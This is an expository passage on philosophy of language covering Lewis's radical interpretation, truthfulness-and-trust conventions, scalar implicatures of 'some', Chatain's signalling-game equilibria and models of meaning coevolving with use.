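- **Rationalization:** Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to spell this out as the choice with the highest expected utility.
- **Truthfulness:** Karl's attitudes to speech fit a convention of truthfulness in his language. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants not to say it unless there is a lion, and he believes that there is one when he hears it.
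- **Generativity:** finitely many rules, preferably simple and uniform ones, give the meanings of all Karl's sentences.
- **Manifestation:** Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- **Triangle:** Karl has the same beliefs and desires whether he expresses them in his language or we express them in ours.

Lewis treated Davidson's problem, in which the interpreter already knows which sentences Karl believes, as one part of his own. He doubted it was a good place to start, because it neglects language as a social practice and how belief shows in other behaviour. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does, treating speech like any other behaviour. Only then would he look for meanings that make Karl truthful. This order suits the case of "some", where the interpreter's main difficulty is not knowing what the speaker knows.

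Philosophers disagree about whether such a problem has a unique solution. Quine held that it does not, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this view through Davidson and Lewis. Lewis conceded that several ways of dividing sentences into parts can yield the same truth conditions, and that several compromises may be equally good if no solution satisfies every principle perfectly. But he refused to believe that two perfect solutions could differ in the truth conditions they give to whole sentences. If anyone proved to him that they could, he wrote, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

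### Truthfulness and trust

In "Languages and Language" (in Gunderson 1975), Lewis asked what connects a population with the language it speaks. He treated a language as a function that pairs sentences with meanings. Infinitely many such functions exist, and English is the one that English speakers use. Lewis held that a population uses a language L if its members follow a convention of truthfulness and trust in L. People are truthful in L if they utter a sentence only when they believe what it means in L (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and they are trusting in L if they believe what the sentences they hear mean in L. Each person has a reason to do both as long as the others do.

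Trust was new. In a signalling game, a signal calls for a particular response from the hearer, as the lanterns did from Revere. Most human conversation does not work like that, so in 1969 Lewis had described the conventions of language as solving a coordination problem among speakers only. According to Schwarz, Lewis was unhappy with this and brought hearers back in 1975 by having them trust speakers. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated the problem of interpreting Karl "in an unduly individualistic way".

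Davidson came to reject the idea that shared conventions make communication possible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lewis's account as one of his targets. His best-known example, from a 1986 paper, is Mrs Malaprop, the character in Sheridan's *The Rivals* who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Hearers understand her although no convention gives her words that meaning. Davidson proposed the term "first meaning" for whatever comes first in the order of interpretation, and let it vary with the speaker and the occasion. An implicature could start from a first meaning as well as from a conventional one, since Kay only needs to know what Mary means by "some" before asking why Mary chose the word. But if the meaning is not conventional, Kay has to work it out anew with each speaker, so every conversation involves some radical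 interpretation.

### Two problems with the same evidence

Kay's problem in the cake case is much easier than the interpreter's. Kay knows the literal meanings of "some" and "all" and wants to know how much cake Mary ate. The interpreter may have seen the cake and know how much Mary ate, but she does not know how much of what Mary conveyed belongs to the meaning of the word and how much Kay inferred from Mary's choice of it. In the draft on The Grice Club, Rothschild similarly distinguishes Lewis's question of how messages come to have meanings at all from the question for an account of implicature, which is what people infer once the meanings are in place.

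The division is not perfectly sharp, because in the lexical uncertainty model, which Bergen (2016) also defends, an ordinary hearer infers some word meanings while interpreting an utterance. But she chooses from a few candidate meanings, while the radical interpreter starts with none.

In a village where everyone always knows how much cake they ate and follows the Gricean strategies, the villagers could be speaking English and drawing implicatures, or speaking a language in which "some" means "only some" and drawing none. The linguist Keny Chatain calls the second language English′ in *Gricean equilibria in a general signaling game*. Someone who observes only the game cannot tell the two languages apart.

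A convention of truthfulness and trust does not distinguish the two languages either. A villager who says "some" believes that she ate only some, which makes her truthful in English′, and therefore also that she ate at least some, which makes her truthful in English. Her hearer believes both things too, and so is trusting in both languages. Chatain points out that any speaker satisfies Quality and Quantity relative to a language in which every sentence is always true, since she can never say anything false and never has anything stronger to say. Because speakers are just as truthful in weaker languages, an interpreter who wants a useful answer should look for the strongest language in which people are still truthful, which in this village is English′.

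Lewis considered a related difficulty in 1975, about a population so fond of irony and metaphor that what its members say is usually false if taken literally. He replied that they are truthful in their language, but not in a second language, which he called literal-£. One can describe the first language by specifying the second and then stating how people systematically depart from it, which may be much simpler than describing the first directly. On this reply, the villagers are truthful in English′, and English is its literal version only if describing English′ by way of English is simpler than describing it directly. It isn't simpler when there are only two words, but it may be for real languages, which have more words and whose speakers do not always know how much cake there was.

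### Evidence for English over English′

**Ignorant speakers.** Suppose someone looks into a few envelopes from a pile, finds money in each, and says, "Some of the envelopes have bills in them." This is a fine thing to say in English. In English′ it would also mean that some of the other envelopes have no money in them, and she doesn't know whether that is true. When Chatain adds uncertain speakers to the game, no way of speaking obeys the maxims relative to English′, because an uncertain speaker has nothing to say in it that she knows to be true.

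The interpreter can use this evidence only if she knows that the speaker has not looked in every envelope. She also has to dismiss the possibility that the speaker is using English′ and has jumped to the conclusion that the others are empty. She can do so by the principle of charity, under which she may not ascribe the same baseless belief to one speaker after another. Suppose that a speaker of English′ would make this mistake 5 per cent of the time. Every "some" from a speaker who has visibly looked in only a few envelopes then multiplies the odds of English over English′ by twenty. If the interpreter sees only that some but not all of the envelopes contain money, and thinks that one speaker in ten has not checked them all, she needs about thirty such utterances to learn as much. In their experiment with Laura's letters, Goodman and Stuhlmüller told participants how many letters Laura had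 opened, but the interpreter is not given this information.

**Cancellation.** In English′, anyone who said "some" and added "maybe even all" would be contradicting herself. An interpreter would notice that people add such remarks without the hesitation or apology that goes with correcting a mistake.

**Negation and conditionals.** The warning "If you eat some of that cake, call a doctor. It has nuts in it" applies to a person who eats the whole cake. In English′, where "some" means "some but not all", it would not. Similarly, "Mary did not eat the cake or the pie" says that she ate neither. If "or" meant "one but not both", the sentence would also be true if she had eaten both, and speakers who knew she had would be willing to say it. The interpreter can see that people do not use the sentence this way, and that they accuse anyone who does of lying.

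The same pattern recurs with "or" and "and", "likely" and "certain", and "warm" and "hot". The weaker word usually suggests that the stronger one does not apply, but not when the speaker is uncertain or the weaker word is in the scope of "not". An interpreter who built an upper limit into the meaning of every weaker word would have to explain, word by word, why the limit so often disappears. One who left the limits out would need to explain the pattern only once. The second approach fits better with Lewis's principle of Generativity, under which rules should be simple and uniform, and with Grice's Modified Occam's Razor: "Senses are not to be multiplied beyond necessity."

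The argument is older than Grice. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Hamilton claimed that "some" is ambiguous. John Stuart Mill replied, in a passage that Franke quotes, that a hearer told "I saw some of your children to-day" may infer that the speaker did not see them all, but not because the words mean it. His explanation anticipates the textbook derivation, including the premise that the speaker knows whether she saw all of them.

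The uniformity is only approximate. When Bob van Tiel and co-workers tested about forty scales in 2016, the proportion of people who drew the inference ranged from almost none to almost everyone. This weakens the case for a single mechanism that works the same way for every scale, but it is hardly evidence for English′, because a limit that was part of a word's meaning should appear nearly every time.

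Exh accounts for most of this evidence just as well as Gricean reasoning does:

| Evidence | English plus Gricean reasoning | English plus Exh |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant speakers say "some" | A speaker who cannot say "all" has not rejected it, so "not all" does not follow | The speaker uses the sentence without Exh |
| "Some, and maybe even all" | The hearer drops an inference that new information has undermined | The addition shows that the sentence had no Exh |
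| Weak readings under "not" and "if" | "Some" is already the more informative choice there | Follows only with a rule that keeps Exh out where it would weaken the sentence |
| The same pattern on many scales | One way of reasoning covers every scale | One silent word covers every scale |

So this evidence counts against English′ and against a language where each weaker word is separately ambiguous. It does not count against Exh, except perhaps in the third row, where the grammatical theory needs an extra rule and Gricean reasoning does not. The strong readings that Chierchia finds in "if" clauses, such as the menu's "salad or dessert", count in favor of Exh.

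Both theories give the word "some" the same literal meaning, so a radical interpreter can write her dictionary without choosing between them. But they give Mary's whole sentence different truth conditions when it contains Exh, and Lewis thought this kind of difference could not remain open forever. Exh is not pronounced, so she would have to look for evidence of it in longer sentences and unusual situations, like the one with the game-show host.

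### When a nearly certain speaker says "all"

The interpreter has so far relied on people saying only what they believe. A theorist can ensure this by imposing the truth constraint, but the interpreter can't, since she doesn't know which messages are true until she knows what they mean. Chatain asks whether truthfulness could arise without the constraint. He lets the players in one of Lewis's games send any message at any time, and looks for an equilibrium in which the speaker obeys Quality and Quantity relative to English. He does not require it to be the only equilibrium or say how people would reach it. Other accounts try to single out the Gricean strategies, but he asks only whether people who already spoke this way would have a reason to continue. His definition of equilibrium is strict, so each strategy must be the only best reply to the other.

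When the speaker always knows how many cookies were eaten, the answer is yes. In his more realistic game, the speaker's type is a number p between 0 and 1, the probability she assigns to all the cookies having been eaten. The hearer responds to her message with a guess q of this number. Grice's maxims require the speaker to say "all" if p is exactly 1 and "some" if it is anything less. One natural payoff for both players is −2(p − q)², so close guesses are almost as good as perfect ones.

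Chatain proves that Gricean speech is then an equilibrium only if the prior rules out speakers who are nearly but not fully certain. More precisely, if both messages have positive probability and the Gricean strategy belongs to an equilibrium, there is some threshold α below 1 such that the probability of α < p < 1 is zero. The theorem covers any continuous payoff for which a perfect guess is best.

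If speakers say "all" only when they are certain it is true, a hearer guesses 1 on hearing "all" and some lower number β on hearing "some". A speaker whose own p is very close to 1 would rather have the hearer guess 1 than β, so she says "all" even though she isn't certain it is true. If such speakers ever occur, Gricean speech is not the best reply to hearers who expect it.

Chatain illustrates this with a phone app that monitors cookies. Half of all speakers have the app and know whether every cookie was eaten, with both outcomes equally likely. The others' confidence that every cookie was eaten is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If everyone speaks in the Gricean way, the hearer's best guess after "some" is a 1/3 probability that all the cookies were eaten. Then a speaker who is 95 per cent sure that the cookies are all gone loses 0.005 by saying "all" and 0.76 by saying "some".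 She does better with "all" whenever she is more than two-thirds sure.

Hearers who notice this will adjust, and speakers will adjust in turn. With these numbers, the cut-off falls from two-thirds and settles at one half. "All" then conveys "probably all", and "some" conveys "probably not all". If the speakers' confidence matches how often they are right, one "all" in eight is false. An interpreter who looked for the strongest language in which everyone is truthful would conclude that "all" means almost nothing. An interpreter therefore has to allow for error and overconfidence, as Lewis did when he required people to fit his principles only for the most part, and she has to decide how much untruthfulness to tolerate.

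One possible reply is that Quality requires less than certainty, so a speaker may assert anything whose probability she puts above some threshold θ. Chatain leaves this for future work, but notes an example from Timothy Williamson that counts against it. In a lottery with 100 tickets, someone who has not seen the result is 99 per cent sure that a given ticket lost, but it would still be wrong for her to tell its owner, "Your ticket did not win."

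The other reply is to change the payoff. Many pragmatic models use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Jacob and colleagues use to keep players near a default. If t(w) is the probability that the speaker gives to situation w, and t′(w) the probability the hearer ends up giving it, the payoff is

−Σ t(w) log(t(w)/t′(w)),

summed over all situations. It is minus infinity if the hearer rules out something that the speaker considers possible. A speaker who is 95 per cent sure, or 99.9 per cent sure, cannot then risk "all", and Gricean speech is an equilibrium whatever the prior. But, as in basic RSA, this builds the truth constraint into the payoffs, and it seems extreme. Few people would treat a tiny chance of misleading someone about cookies as infinitely bad.

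### Coffee or tea

Chatain's last example shows that even an infinite penalty does not always rescue Gricean speech. Someone asks what is in the cupboard. It contains coffee, tea or both, and nothing else. The speaker can say "coffee", "tea", "coffee or tea" or "coffee and tea", and the payoff is again the Kullback–Leibler one. The prior makes nine speakers in ten fully informed:

| What the speaker knows | Prior probability | What the maxims require her to say |
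|---|---|---|
| There is coffee and no tea | 0.3 | "coffee" |
| There is tea and no coffee | 0.3 | "tea" |
| There are both | 0.3 | "coffee and tea" |
| There is coffee, and an even chance of tea | 0.03 | "coffee" |
| There is tea, and an even chance of coffee | 0.03 | "tea" |
| The three possibilities are equally likely | 0.04 | "coffee or tea" |

Suppose all speakers follow the last column. Most people who say "coffee" know that there is no tea, so someone who hears it should give tea a probability of only 0.015/0.33, or about 4.5 per cent. After "coffee or tea", the hearer treats the three possibilities as equally likely.

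Now take the speaker who knows that there is coffee and thinks there is an even chance of tea. If she says "coffee", as she should, her loss is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.045) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.955) ≈ 0.88.

Chatain prints 1.96 here, which must be a slip. Rounding the hearer's 4.5 per cent up to 5, as he does, gives 0.83. If she says "coffee or tea", her loss is log 1.5, or about 0.41. That is about half as large, so his conclusion that Gricean speech is not an equilibrium still holds, but by a smaller margin. With this prior, anyone who knows that there is coffee and gives tea more than about a 35 per cent chance also does better with the weaker sentence.

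The trouble comes from the hearers' assumption that speakers are well informed, which usually helps to derive implicatures. The more confident hearers are that speakers know what is in the cupboard, the more strongly "coffee" conveys "no tea", and the worse it serves a speaker who is unsure about the tea. Chatain proves more generally that if hearers give a higher probability to both drinks after "coffee or tea" than after "coffee", an equilibrium exists only if the prior includes no speakers who know that there is coffee and are nearly certain that there is tea.

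This looks wrong as a prediction about people. A helpful speaker who can see the coffee would be unlikely to answer "coffee or tea", since that would leave the hearer thinking there was a one-third chance of no coffee. She would say "coffee, and maybe tea", which the game does not allow. The example therefore shows less about what cooperative people would do than about how much depends on which sentences the theorist lets them use, as the symmetry problem does for "some but not all". The theorem about near-certainty is harder to avoid by adding sentences, though "almost certainly all" would help there too.

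Chatain sees two ways to explain his results if they are correct. The first is that Grice's maxims do not describe how people speak, even when they cooperate fully. People would then assert things they are merely confident of, and would sometimes choose a weaker sentence because it leaves a possibility open. The second is that the maxims hold but speech is not in equilibrium, so speakers, hearers or both do not choose the best response to each other. Chatain also allows that his set-up may be wrong, for instance in treating the hearer's task as guessing a probability.

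The first response fits everyday life fairly well, since people regularly say "They ate all the cookies" after a glance at an empty jar. The second response has some support from the sandwich experiment of Cremers and colleagues, where listeners allowed for a use of "the sandwich" that no speaker made. But that response would be awkward for Lewis, because if hearers and speakers respond poorly to each other, a convention of truthfulness and trust explains less about which language they speak.

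### Meaning and use evolving together

Neither of Chatain's responses explains how a community comes to have a language like English. Jäger addressed part of this in his 2007 paper "Game Dynamics Connects Semantics and Pragmatics". In the draft on The Grice Club, Rothschild describes that model as very similar to Franke's, except that Jäger intended the steps as stages of evolution and not as steps in anyone's reasoning. A community starts by using a word literally and gradually adopts habits that serve people better, which leads to the implicature.

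This makes it puzzling that "some" has kept its weak literal meaning, as have its counterparts in many other languages. Once everyone uses "some" to convey "not all", children hear it used just as they would if the language were English′. The implicature should then become part of the literal meaning, as implicatures sometimes do, and English′ should replace English.

Thomas Brochhagen, Franke and van Rooij took up this puzzle in their 2018 paper "Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use". In their model, each member of a population has a lexicon, which gives the words' literal meanings, and a habit of use, which may be literal or pragmatic. Types who communicate successfully become more common. Each new generation learns its lexicon and habits from what the previous one says, and may learn them wrongly.

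Selection for communicative success eliminates literal users of English. If the two types of Mary are equally likely, a literal speaker and a literal hearer who guesses at random after "some" understand each other only 62.5 per cent of the time. But selection, like Chatain's observer, cannot distinguish pragmatic speakers of English from speakers of English′, because they understand each other perfectly whenever everyone is well informed.

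Learning breaks the tie between English and English′. Brochhagen and colleagues assume that learners slightly prefer simpler meanings, and that "some" is simpler without an upper limit than with one. Suppose a child hears only well-informed speakers. Everything she hears is equally likely in English and English′, so it doesn't change her beliefs about which language they speak. If she started out thinking English twice as likely, and chooses a language in proportion to her confidence, she will settle on English two times in three, even if both her parents speak English′. If she chooses whichever is likelier, she will always settle on English. In the 2018 model, neither the pressure to communicate successfully nor the pressure to be easy to learn is enough alone, but together they lead to a population that mostly combines the weak literal meaning with pragmatic use.

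The result depends on a preference for simplicity that the modellers built in, and a critic could ask for independent evidence that children find "at least some" easier to learn than "some but not all". Another explanation relies on ignorant speakers instead of this preference. A community that spoke English′ would have no short way to say what Laura knows after opening two of her three letters. Its members would benefit from a weaker word, and children who heard people use "some" in such situations would have direct evidence of what it means. If one speaker in ten is ignorant, this evidence occurs often enough for a child to notice, though the child, like any other interpreter, would have to know that the speaker had not opened the last letter.
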